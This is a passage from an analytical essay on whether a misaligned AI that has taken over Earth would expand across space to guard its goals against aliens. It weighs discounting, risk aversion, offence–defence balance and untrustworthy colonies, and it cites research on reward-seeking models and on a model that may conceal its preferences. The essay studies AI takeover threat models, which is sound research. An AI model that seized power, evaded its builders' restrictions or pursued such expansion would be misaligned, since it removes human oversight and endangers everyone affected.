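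Thornley and MacAskill argue that preferences shaped like their curve would survive reflection. An agent with these preferences still maximizes expected utility, so no series of trades that it accepts one by one can leave it worse off overall. If so, this more stable kind of satiability is less reassuring here, because an AI whose satisfaction levels off still wants every small gain in *S*. A threshold could stop it from wanting those gains, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a threshold would last.

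Risk aversion also has a different effect once an AI is in control. Thornley and MacAskill favor it for AIs that might rebel, because a risk-averse AI would rather accept a small, probable payment than gamble on ruling the universe. Once an AI rules Earth and has all it needs, aliens expose it to a risk it did not choose, and its risk aversion becomes a reason to insure against that risk.

How much insurance the AI would want depends on whether its satisfaction accumulates over time. Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs would care almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing it, since a modest early success makes later losses matter much less. Suppose the AI cares about the total number of years the car has been red, and its satisfaction levels off after the first million. If contact comes after a billion red years, it has almost nothing left to lose. The formula V(r)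 = u(r) × S(r) omits this possibility because it counts every year as a new benefit.

### How much the distant future counts

An AI that does not discount the future would value the safety in the example at 0.0135, nearly three times 0.005. An AI as impatient as a typical investor would ignore it. Thornley and MacAskill use a discount rate of 10 per cent a year to estimate what it would cost to pay an AI, and at that rate something 500 years away keeps less than a billionth of a billionth of its value. The decision would be close only at rates around one part in a billion a year, and nobody has an obvious reason to train an AI to have a rate that low. In practice, whether expected contact pushes the AI to expand probably depends on whether it discounts the future at all.

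Today's language models do seem to discount future rewards. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of AI models' preferences, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various larger sums after 1 to 60 months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward delayed by time *t* is worth 1/(1 + *kt*) of its face value, and larger models fit this curve better than smaller ones did. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues measured *k* with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between sooner and later sums. They found values below 0.005 a day, against about 0.013 for people, so the models were three to eight times as patient.

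The shape of an AI's discount curve matters more than how patient the AI is. A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first but has a very long tail. Suppose the car could stay red for ten trillion years. With *k* at 0.005 a day, about 30 per cent of the total discounted value would lie more than a billion years ahead, close to the 37 per cent in the example. An AI that discounted exponentially, and was equally impatient over the first year, would give those years almost no weight. So a model that seems impatient about money over the next month might still have a reason to worry about aliens.

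A curve extrapolated from five years to ten trillion deserves little trust. The models' preferences are also unstable over short periods. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one 47 to 53 per cent of the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Several leading models chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. That shows they can reason about a deadline, but not that they have a settled view of how much the future matters.

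### Whether the AI would think about aliens

An AI that never considered aliens would have no reason to defend itself against them. Yudkowsky once proposed designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about distant civilizations. He worried that an AI trying to predict a hostile superintelligence in detail might end up running something close to a copy of it, and that the copy might escape. The AI might also give in to blackmail from a being it had only imagined, or create conscious minds in its simulations and mistreat them. He saw little to lose by ruling the subject out, since no known task requires an AI to think about aliens.

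Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that he was not worried about the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence, and that the field should avoid ideas that sound crazy unless it has an unusually solid case for them. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind an AI with limited preferences and a lot of computing power, which might come to contain something smaller but hostile and without limits. He agreed that this was not the first problem to raise with sceptics.

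The proposal would be hard to use to prevent expansion. Yudkowsky himself noted that it would mean blocking a question an advanced AI would come to naturally, for instance when it wondered why the sky looks empty. Defensive expansion also takes much less thought than simulating an alien mind. The AI needs only a rough probability that somebody will come, and it could get one from astronomy. Any language model whose training data covers a large part of the internet has already been exposed to many discussions of the subject. An AI that has taken over Earth against its builders' wishes has also escaped at least some of the restrictions they meant it to have.

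### What trained AIs seem to want

Some researchers expect that the unintended goals of trained AIs will take few resources to satisfy. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026, Alex Mallen argues that the leading candidate for such a goal is a desire for something like the reward an AI receives in training. If an AI wants a grader to give it a high score, its developers can arrange that with almost no resources. Mallen compares this to hunger, which doesn't threaten other people as long as nobody has to steal to eat.

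Mallen also lists preferences that would be hard to satisfy, including influencing future versions of the model and goals about things far away or in the distant future. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published two months earlier, makes a similar distinction. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task, but training might equally produce an AI that wants to go on being deployed. The first AI doesn't care what happens a billion years from now, while the second has a goal with no natural end. Both might look easily satisfied to the people who trained them.

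Asking models about their preferences has not settled much. When Mallen let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 choose a reward for doing a task, it generally denied having preferences of this kind. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it succeeded. Mallen does not fully trust the denials, because a summary of the model's reasoning suggested it considered such preferences undesirable.

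Experiments with gambles give more measurable evidence, but the results conflict. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found some degree of risk aversion in all twelve models it tested on a portfolio of investments, as we would expect if the models valued extra money less and less. However, the preferences changed with the wording of the prompts, and adding options could change how the models chose among the existing ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) offered an open model, Qwen3-8B, a choice between a probable moderate payment and a less probable prize of astronomical size. The model took the moderate payment only about 2 per cent of the time. After training on gambles worth up to $100, it did so about 70 per cent of the time.

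Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of an AI for which extra resources soon lose their value, and trained four open models to behave as described. The training made the models substantially more risk-averse, though it worked much better on Google's Gemma models than on the Qwen ones. All four also became more inclined to prefer earlier rewards. That side effect may matter more here than the risk aversion, because an AI that wants its reward soon has less reason to care about eventual contact with aliens. At 31 billion parameters, even the largest model was far smaller than any system expected to be capable of taking over a planet.

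None of this evidence is about an AI that has already taken over, and the takeover would be evidence about its goals. Mallen argues that an AI whose wants all take few resources to satisfy, and whose developers reliably satisfy them, would not rebel unless it were more confident of winning than of continuing to get what it wanted. An AI that seized power anyway might do so because it did not trust people to keep supplying its reward. It would have fought for security, not territory. It would also have shown that it was willing to take drastic action for a small gain in *S*, and if it wanted the reward to continue indefinitely, it would have the same reason to guard against aliens.

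An AI's modest goals may also give way to more ambitious ones as it works, a danger listed in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. A single copy might pick up a long-term goal by chance, or because somebody gave it an especially ambitious task, and then pass the goal on to other copies through shared memory. If first contact is hundreds of millions of years away, there would be many opportunities for this to happen before then.

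## Whether more territory brings more security

An AI with satiable goals that wants its achievement to last would welcome any increase in *S*, the chance that the achievement survives contact. Whether expanding would raise *S* enough to be worthwhile depends on the resources expansion requires and on how much size helps in a war between civilizations. The resource requirement is much easier to estimate.

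### What expansion costs

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out four versions of their plan to reach every galaxy in range, each using probes that carry a 30-gram replicator. The versions differ in how the probe brakes on arrival. Braking limits the probe's speed because a faster probe needs far more fuel to stop. In each version, collectors around the Sun turn a third of its output into usable power, and the launchers turn half of that power into motion.

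| How the probe brakes | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Weight at launch | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket, slowed by cosmic expansion | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes |

A grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light, so the fastest plans call for sending 40 probes to each galaxy in the hope that one arrives. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

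William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) also estimates that reaching every star system in the Milky Way and the galaxies beyond it would take as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. The essay cites Armstrong and Sandberg, so this is probably the same estimate.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asked how fast a civilization could settle the universe if it spared no expense. Suppose it can turn matter entirely into energy, makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and spends the rest on launching them. The probes then leave at

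v = c √(1 − f²)

where *c* is the speed of light, so an even split gives 87 per cent of light speed. On these assumptions, the mass of one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of the speed of light.

That would consume the Sun, which an AI with only one star would be unlikely to want. It could instead settle nearby stars first and use their energy for the long trips. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years going directly, but it arrives in 214 if it first spends a decade or more gathering resources nearby. This approach fails if the new resources take too long to put to use, and it works better on longer journeys.

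Suppose the launches deprived the AI of everything it enjoys for six hours. An AI that discounts the future by one part in a billion a year would count that as losing less than a trillionth of its future. If it thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of contact a billion years from now, the probes would be worth launching if they raised its chance of surviving contact by about one in 80 billion. The heaviest plan, which uses 500-ton replicators and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, would have to raise that chance by about one in 5,000.

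The energy needed to expand is very unlikely to stop an AI from doing so. Other drawbacks, such as the danger that a distant colony turns on its founder, do not shrink when launches take less energy.

### How much size matters

The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to take a territory with those needed to hold it. It depends on the rivals and the place, since a wall that stops one army may not stop another. Defence dominance means that holding territory requires far fewer resources than taking it.

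Economists who study conflict often use a formula like this for the chance that a defender holds out:

p = d rᵐ / (d rᵐ + Rᵐ)

Here *r* is the defender's resources and *R* the attacker's. The defender's advantage, *d*, multiplies the weight of its resources, and *m* sets how strongly size decides the outcome. If *m* is 0, size makes no difference.

Suppose a defender has one galaxy and a rival has a million. If *m* = 1 and the defender has no advantage (*d* = 1), *p* is about one in a million. It reaches one half when *d* is a million and 0.99 when *d* is 100 million. If size counts for less (*m* = 0.5), *p* reaches 0.99 when *d* is only 100,000.

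The AI can also improve its chances by holding more. With *m* = 1 and the same rival, its chance of surviving an attack would be:

| Defender's advantage (*d*) | Holding 1 galaxy | Holding 1,000 galaxies | Holding 1 million galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 100 million | 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.99999999 |

Against a rival with a million galaxies and without a defender's advantage, an AI with a thousand galaxies is in nearly as hopeless a position as an AI with one. It has to become about as large as its rival to have an even chance. This is possible, because a million galaxies is well within the range that Hanson and colleagues expect a grabby civilization to reach. With a defender's advantage of a million, an AI with one galaxy already has an even chance, and expanding to a thousand makes its success nearly certain.

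With a defensive advantage of 100 million, the thousand galaxies add only about one percentage point of security if contact occurs. If the chance of contact is 15 per cent, the overall gain is about 0.15 percentage points. An AI that saw more than about one chance in 670 of its own outposts causing an equally bad loss would do better to keep to its one galaxy. With an advantage of a trillion, the threshold falls to about one chance in 7 million. So more territory improves security only where defence is not strongly dominant, and how dominant it must be depends on how far the AI trusts its own colonies.

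The AI in the scenario has one star, though, and the Milky Way has about 250 billion. Against a rival with a million galaxies, a defender with one star would need an advantage of about 25 billion billion to have a 0.99 chance of surviving with *m* = 1, and about 50 billion with *m* = 0.5. If the formula holds over such a range, settling the home galaxy multiplies the AI's odds of surviving far more than any later step. An AI could therefore get most of the security that size offers without leaving the Milky Way.

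### The case for defence dominance

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made the case for defence in a 2026 video based on an AI researcher's analysis. He imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each fully settled by a civilization with every technology that known physics allows. He considers three kinds of weapon.

Lasers are the most frightening weapon. If an attacker combined the light of enough stars, it could deliver about 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet in the next galaxy. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. The beam travels at the speed of light, so it would arrive without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could still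 hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but it could hit habitats that change course at random only by luck.

Missiles moving at close to the speed of light can steer, so they can chase a moving target, but they arrive after the light from their launch. The warning is

distance × (c/v − 1)

in years, if the distance is in light years. For a missile from Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light that is roughly a quarter of a million years. At 99 per cent it is about 25,000. The defender doesn't have to destroy the missile, because a small push sideways will make it miss.

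A rough calculation suggests that deflecting an attack could take far less energy than launching one. Suppose an attacker throws a comet the size of Halley's, about 200 trillion kilograms, at half the speed of light. Accelerating it would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in two hours. A sideways push of one metre per second, given a light year away, would make it miss by about 63,000 kilometres, five times the width of Earth. If the defender pushed with light alone and all of it hit the comet, this would take less than a thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. In practice much of the light would miss, and the comet could steer back, but the defender could use about 40 million times as much energy before matching what the attacker used.

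Invasion fleets have to stop when they arrive. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion-powered craft that slows down from 80 per cent of the speed of light must weigh about 450,000 times as much at departure as what it lands. Its braking exhaust would also point at the defender and be visible for thousands of years, and it would land among enemies who already hold all the local materials. These disadvantages are the best reason to think *d* could be very large, but the argument depends on the engine. With the antimatter rockets in the same paper, the mass ratio at that speed falls to about seven.

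A huge attacker also can't use all its force at once. If only the galaxies on the surface of its territory can strike soon enough, its usable force grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its size. A rival with a million galaxies could then use the force of only about ten thousand. A patient attacker could spend a few hundred million years moving resources to its border, so this limit helps defenders most against rivals that are unwilling to wait.

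Conquest may also fail to bring more resources. Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources from their owner, reasoning that a civilization able to turn matter into energy could burn everything it has before an invader reaches it. The invader would use up resources in the war and gain none. Sandberg notes that this argument fails if the invader wants something other than resources. An AI guarding a red car would also destroy the car if it burned its own solar system. The threat might still deter a neighbour that wants resources, but it would not deter one that attacks from fear.

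MacAskill's argument in Forethought's essay is more cautious than Wiblin's. He thinks it plausible that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. He also points out that earlier periods when defence had the advantage, such as the ages of castles and trench warfare, ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. Space might be different because a civilization can eventually run out of things to invent.

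### Reasons for doubt

In a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, and that their confidence surprises him. He does not claim expertise in the physics. If they are wrong, he expects civilizations with other aims to face arms races against rivals that enjoy building weapons and so have no interest in stopping. When asked about meeting mature, power-seeking aliens, he said that a civilization that had restrained its own competitiveness would lose or end up in such a race, but he guessed that no aliens are close enough for this to matter.

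One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence dominates at about 80 per cent. The commenter reasoned that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever gets to some resources first can protect them with a small part of what they yield. The commenter also gave a serious counterargument: the most efficient large structures may be too slow to dodge attacks, in which case making them safe means giving up much of their efficiency. The 80 per cent estimate is one person's untested judgment.

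An AI with satiable goals could probably tolerate inefficient structures. Its greater problem is that Wiblin's argument is about a prepared civilization spread across a galaxy. He says a civilization is most vulnerable when it is clustered around a few predictable objects, including a swarm of collectors around the Sun. An AI that took over Earth, built a swarm and stopped expanding would be in this position.

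Distance would not protect the AI for long either, because an expanding rival could settle nearby stars and attack from there. A missile launched from the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, at 90 per cent of the speed of light would give less than six months' warning. An attacker firing a laser from there would be aiming with information only about eight years out of date by the time the beam arrived. Most of the advantages Wiblin describes grow with distance, so an AI that let rivals settle all around it would lose them.

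*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that space war favours whoever strikes first. It compares this with the early Cold War, when a nuclear attack could come from any direction with little warning, could not be stopped and would be devastating. An attacker could sneak into the distant cloud of comets around the Sun and throw the defender's own comets at it. Nobody could then tell who was responsible, which undermines the threat of retaliation that deterred attacks during the Cold War. An attacker could also throw one civilization's comet at another to start a war between them.

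The essay concedes that defenders can see attackers from far away, shelter behind any amount of rock and use oceans to carry off heat, and that it isn't clear whether a well-defended planet would beat a comet with its own lasers. The defenders it considers live on one planet and have few weapons beyond it. An AI with a swarm around its star and copies of itself scattered through the comet cloud would be much harder to kill. But identifying the attacker would still be a problem, and it would still be tempting to strike first if a rival is still small.

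Some weapons could make the size of a territory irrelevant. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact) and vacuum decay as dangers that could destroy a whole galaxy. He argues that with many independent actors and enough time, someone will almost inevitably create one.

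Vacuum decay is the extreme case. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. According to Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, if any patch of it dropped to a lower state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and alter the laws of physics as it went. *Vacuum Decay*, an online discussion of their survey of experts, raises the possibility that a civilization might prepare vacuum decay as a weapon for defence, or threaten to use it to gain supremacy.

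Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it. The online essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance at about 25 per cent for a sufficiently advanced civilization, but rates it very unlikely with the resources of a single solar system. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed about 40 per cent. On those figures, building the weapon might take a galaxy's resources, which is far more than an AI with one star has but a tiny share of what a rival with a million galaxies has. In the contest formula this is close to *m* = 0, where owning more galaxies doesn't help.

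The commenter treated vacuum decay as separate from the question of defence dominance because it wins nobody any resources. That is reasonable if the question is who will end up with the galaxies. But an AI that only wants its car to stay red would lose the car whether an attacker seized its resources or triggered vacuum decay.

### What outposts could add

Territory could protect the AI in ways that have little to do with its total resources. More territory could provide earlier warning, keep rivals at a distance, hold spare copies of whatever the AI values, and keep resources out of a rival's hands.

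A distant outpost gives no earlier warning of a bright rocket launch, because its signal travels no faster than the light of the launch itself. Outposts are more useful for spotting cold, dark objects, such as a comet with its engines off, which a telescope at home might miss until it was too late. A few sensors are enough for this, and they don't need weapons. Wiblin also suggests seeding clouds of dust along likely approaches, which would damage fast missiles and light them up.

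A buffer is meant to stop rivals from settling close by, but its outposts could stay small until they were needed. Sandberg cites an estimate that a newly arrived probe would take about 40 years to put a star's resources to use, so a dormant replicator at each star could become a working defence if it had at least 40 years' warning. Getting that much warning of missiles launched at 90 per cent of the speed of light means keeping rivals about 360 light years away. At 99 per cent, the distance is about 4,000 light years. Both distances fit well inside the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across.

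These outposts would work only if the AI trusted them to activate for the right reasons. They would also have to detect the rival's approach, since a quiet probe that landed unnoticed could build up in the same 40 years.

Of the four, dispersal takes the fewest resources. Armstrong and Sandberg mention supernovas and gamma-ray bursts as reasons for a civilization to spread beyond a few stars, and copies spread out for those reasons would also help against an enemy. But dispersal protects only things that can exist in more than one place. An AI that wants a certain proof to survive can store it at a thousand stars. If it cares about one particular car, a perfect replica in another galaxy may be worthless to it, and its outposts can only help by guarding the original.

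For copies to protect an AI against vacuum decay, they would have to be very far away. Ord puts the limit for sending a message home at about 8 billion light years. If an outpost were settled beyond that distance, a bubble of altered space that later started from Earth could never catch up with it. Two such outposts on opposite sides of the sky would also be out of each other's range. No single bubble could then destroy every copy, though each outpost might have dangerous neighbours of its own. Protection against vacuum decay is the only purpose for which an AI would need to cross much of the reachable universe, and it might take only a few dozen probes.

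Denying territory to rivals requires the widest expansion. In the contest formula, halving the attacker's resources improves the defender's odds as much as doubling the defender's own, so claiming a galaxy that a rival would otherwise have taken both strengthens the defender and weakens the rival. But taking a thousand galaxies from a rival that will have a million hardly weakens it, so denial matters only to an AI that expands on a similar scale. Sandberg shows that if such an AI knew how often other civilizations arise, it should concentrate on the distance at which it expects to meet them. Nearer space contains little and would probably still be free later, and others would already hold most of what lies farther out. If rivals were so rare that this distance lay beyond the reachable universe, the AI would not have to worry about them.

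Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization could guard territory without using it by placing "police probes" throughout the universe. The probes would stay out of the way and act only to prevent unauthorized changes, whether by aliens or by groups that had broken away from the civilization itself. Armstrong and Sandberg think the probes could last indefinitely with the right system of backups.

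Whether the probes could hold the territory they claim depends on the same offence–defence balance. A dormant 30-gram probe on an asteroid could keep out a rival fleet that landed beside it only if it activated in time and defenders had a large advantage. With an advantage that large, an AI that had settled its own galaxy would have little to fear from those rivals. Vacuum decay is an exception, because a single hostile group anywhere in range could use it to destroy everything. A probe might prevent that by sabotaging the equipment before it was finished, even if it could not hold the galaxy against an army.

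## The dangers of expanding and other ways to stay safe

An AI that stations probes in distant galaxies has to trust them for billions of years, and it cannot recall them if they turn out to be untrustworthy. Arguments for defensive expansion often leave this out. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Miller and Felton's 2017 view that settling the neighbourhood may be "a prudent means of self-defense" even for a peaceful species, because an imperialistic species could easily evolve on some distant planet. That passage compares expanding with doing nothing, but step 4 of the argument also requires that expanding be safer than waiting, hiding, threatening or making a deal, and that it not create enemies as dangerous as the aliens.

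### Colonies as rivals

A colony that cannot wait years for orders has to make its own decisions, including about war. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, points out that the logic of conflict between species therefore applies just as much to a home world and its colonies. The radio astronomer Drake (1985) listed fear of this among the possible reasons why no colonists have reached Earth. He thought human history supported the fear but did not know whether it was a good guide to what happens elsewhere in the galaxy. He favoured the explanation that travel between the stars takes far too much energy, but that looks weaker given Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates.

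Two years earlier, Carl Sagan and William Newman had made the stronger claim that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes at all, as Wiley (2011) recounts in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. They argued that a mutated probe might destroy its makers, or keep copying itself until it had turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes. Frank Tipler, whose paper they were answering, had already conceded the danger but argued that engineers could design probes so that a faulty copy would not work. Wiley adds that an advanced civilization's probes would be at least as intelligent as people and would notice if one of their offspring was dangerously abnormal. He suggests that if we cannot imagine the disaster happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, we should not expect it of probes.

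The test is less reassuring than Wiley intends. Brilliant explorers seem unlikely to multiply like a cancer, but they might well break with the country that sent them. The intelligence that helps a colony catch copying errors also lets it reconsider its instructions.

Chyba and Hand suggest that mutant probes would prey on the others and slow the expansion. Wiley answers that the predators would start behind and travel no faster, so they could never overtake a wave that keeps moving outward. But the founder of the wave stays at the centre, where predators can reach it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* draws a more moderate lesson from Sagan and Newman, predicting that a strategic AI would still expand, but slowly and with copying it could control and audit.

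In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), the philosopher Torres turned the worry about colonies into a general argument. Settlers on different planets would evolve apart, alter their bodies and minds, and develop separate languages, religions and governments, until they could no longer read one another's intentions. Each group would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see its weapons as a sign that it planned to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

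On Earth the usual remedy is a government strong enough to keep order, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres argues that no Leviathan could keep order across interstellar distances. A ship that left in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would reach a planet 20 light years away in 2098, and news of its arrival would reach Earth in 2118. Threats of retaliation would also fail, because a victim with billions of possible enemies could not tell which one had attacked.

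The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, and that beings who design their own successors would leave these traits behind. He also thinks Torres treats very different distances as if they were alike. Delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and ancient empires coped with delays of years. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects that Torres describes.

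Ćirković also calls interstellar warfare close to a contradiction in terms. Like Wiblin, he thinks defenders would have the advantage, and like Sandberg, he expects them to destroy whatever an attacker wanted before losing it. He adds that an attacker seeking resources could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. He calculates that a weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by scattering its stars would need more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 suns would release, and would take tens of millions of years to work.

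An AI need not inherit territorial instincts, but that only partly helps, because the security dilemma can arise whenever two parties cannot check each other's plans. Copies of an AI start out much more alike than Torres's settlers, and exact copying could keep their goals the same for a long time. But identical goals can still conflict. If an AI wants reward for itself, each of its copies will want reward for itself, and a thousand of them could fight over it. Copies that all want one particular car to stay red would not have this conflict, though they might disagree about how to protect it.

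Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a guard AI with overwhelming power in the colony the probe founds. The guard would stop colonists from seizing other people's territory or building weapons that could destroy everyone, and it would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself on board. It has to be in the colony because a response from another galaxy would come millions of years late. The proposal is meant for human settlers, and Forethought admits a serious weakness. If all the guards are identical, one bug could be fatal everywhere, but using more designs makes it likelier that one of them is flawed. A misaligned AI's guards would probably be copies or successors of itself, so trusting them would raise the same problem as trusting the colonies.

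Hanson expects human governments to consider banning interstellar colonies. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that one colony that escapes control and spreads can undo the success of all the others, and that the problem worsens as colonies multiply. He accepts that a ban would leave a civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met a grabby one. But the meeting might be a billion years away, and he suspects the disadvantage would carry little weight against more immediate concerns.

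An AI has to weigh the same two dangers. Let *A* be the chance that aliens destroy what it values if it stays at home, *B* the chance that they do so if it expands, and *C* the chance that its own colonies do. Leaving timing aside, it should expand only if

C < A − B

In the earlier example, the AI gave contact a 15 per cent chance, and expanding cut its chance of losing everything on contact from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. That makes A − B equal to 0.0135, so *C* must be below about one in 74 for expansion to be worthwhile. Discounting the future by one part in a billion a year weakens the case for expansion, lowering the limit to about one in 670. The aliens count for less because they are a billion or more years away, but the colonies count for almost as much as before because they could turn on the AI within a few thousand years.

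If the AI settled all 250 billion stars in the Milky Way, keeping the total risk to one in 74 would mean each colony could have only about one chance in 20 trillion of ruining everything. That overstates the problem, because a single rebel star would face many loyal ones. A rebel star would also be far weaker than a civilization with a million galaxies, so defences that couldn't stop aliens might still stop rebels. But rebels would start close by and know their founder's methods. Colonies built to one design might also all go wrong together, leaving no loyal ones to help.

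The limit is much easier to meet with fewer colonies. A thousand outposts could each have about a 1 in 74,000 chance of causing disaster and still meet it. An AI that wanted only sensors and a buffer around its home could probably accept that risk more readily than the risk of filling a galaxy.

### Waiting

An AI with no rivals nearby does not have to decide at once. Suppose a civilization begins to expand from *D* light years away, at a speed *v* given as a fraction of the speed of light. The light from its departure takes *D* years to arrive and its front takes D/v years. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the AI therefore has

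D (1/v − 1)

years of warning, which is the formula given earlier for missiles. If the AI launches its own probes as soon as it sees that light, and they travel as fast as the aliens do, the two fronts meet halfway across whatever distance remains. For aliens who set out from a billion light years away, the figures are:

| Speed of both fronts | Warning | Distance to the aliens when their light arrives | How far the AI gets before they meet |
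|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 500 million light years | 250 million light years |
| 80% | 250 million years | 200 million light years | 100 million light years |
| 99% | about 10 million years | 10 million light years | 5 million light years |

An AI that set out at the same time as the aliens would expand 500 million light years before meeting them, whatever speed they both travelled at. If both travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, an AI that waits to set out until it sees the aliens gets only a fifth as far and reaches less than one per cent of the volume.

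An AI that wanted territory for its own sake would find this disastrous, but one that wanted only safety might accept it. Settling the home galaxy would give it most of the security that size can offer, and even 10 million years would be enough time to settle it many times over. Such an AI could therefore keep launchers ready, watch the sky, and accept the danger of colonies only once it knew aliens were coming.

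This plan depends on seeing expanding civilizations early enough. Quiet ones would give little or no warning, and very fast ones might arrive too soon after they were seen. A civilization expanding at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light from a billion light years away would give about 100,000 years of warning, roughly the time a wave of probes needs to cross the Milky Way. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a craft so fast that a year of travel takes less than an hour by its own clock. A signal sent at the start of that year would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the craft. Dust between the galaxies makes such speeds hard to sustain over long distances, but an AI could not be sure that nobody had solved the problem.

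Waiting for a fixed period loses far less territory. Suppose the AI and the aliens both expand at 80 per cent of the speed of light and would meet in a billion years, when each had covered 800 million light years. If the AI starts a million years late, the fronts meet half a million years later, and the AI's front has travelled 400,000 light years less. It loses 0.05 per cent of its radius, or about 0.15 per cent of its final volume. This loss is still very small, though it is roughly seven times what Ord's figures give for a universe without rivals.

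A million years of testing could easily be worth losing 0.15 per cent of the volume. In the example without discounting, expanding improved the AI's chances by 0.0135. Even if that protection grew in direct proportion to volume, the loss would lower the AI's chances by only about 1 in 50,000. The delay would be worthwhile if the extra time reduced the chance of a disaster with its colonies by more than that. Forethought similarly suggests delaying human expansion until technology is close to its limits, so that the designers of the guards know what they have to guard against.

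However, starting 100 million years late would lose the AI about 14 per cent of its volume, and by then it would probably have little left to learn about building reliable probes. Unless it finds that colonies cannot be made safe, or that no aliens are coming, it will eventually have no reason to keep waiting.

### Hiding

Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* gave its name to the idea that civilizations stay silent because any that reveal themselves are destroyed. Naudé traces the idea to two premises: no civilization can be certain of another's intentions, and a weak civilization may quickly overtake others technologically. If both hold, destroying any civilization you find is a precaution, even if it seems harmless.

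Naudé models this as two games. In one, Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal, and aliens who hear it can reply, ignore it or strike. Nobody gains or loses anything unless the aliens strike, in which case Earth is lost and the aliens gain by removing a possible threat. They would therefore strike, so Earth should stay silent. In the other game, the aliens have already found Earth. If they do nothing, Earth can then strike and would gain from it, so the aliens strike first.

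Both conclusions follow from the assumptions that a friendly exchange is worth nothing to either side, a strike takes no effort and always works, and nobody else is watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume all the players are known to everyone. Dam asks what happens if an agent can never be sure who the players are. This matters because an unseen third party might punish the striker, help it, or destroy its target.

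In Dam's numerical example, an agent knows its neighbour will attack it at every later step. With two later steps, the agent lasts 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking is better if nobody else is there. If there may be unseen parties, striking remains better whatever the agent believes they would do, as long as it puts the chance that any of them acts at 44.5 per cent or less. Above that limit, some beliefs make another choice better. The limit falls to 39.8 per cent with six later steps and to 3.9 per cent with two hundred, so the longer an agent plans to survive, the less it can rely on reasoning that considers only the neighbour it has found.

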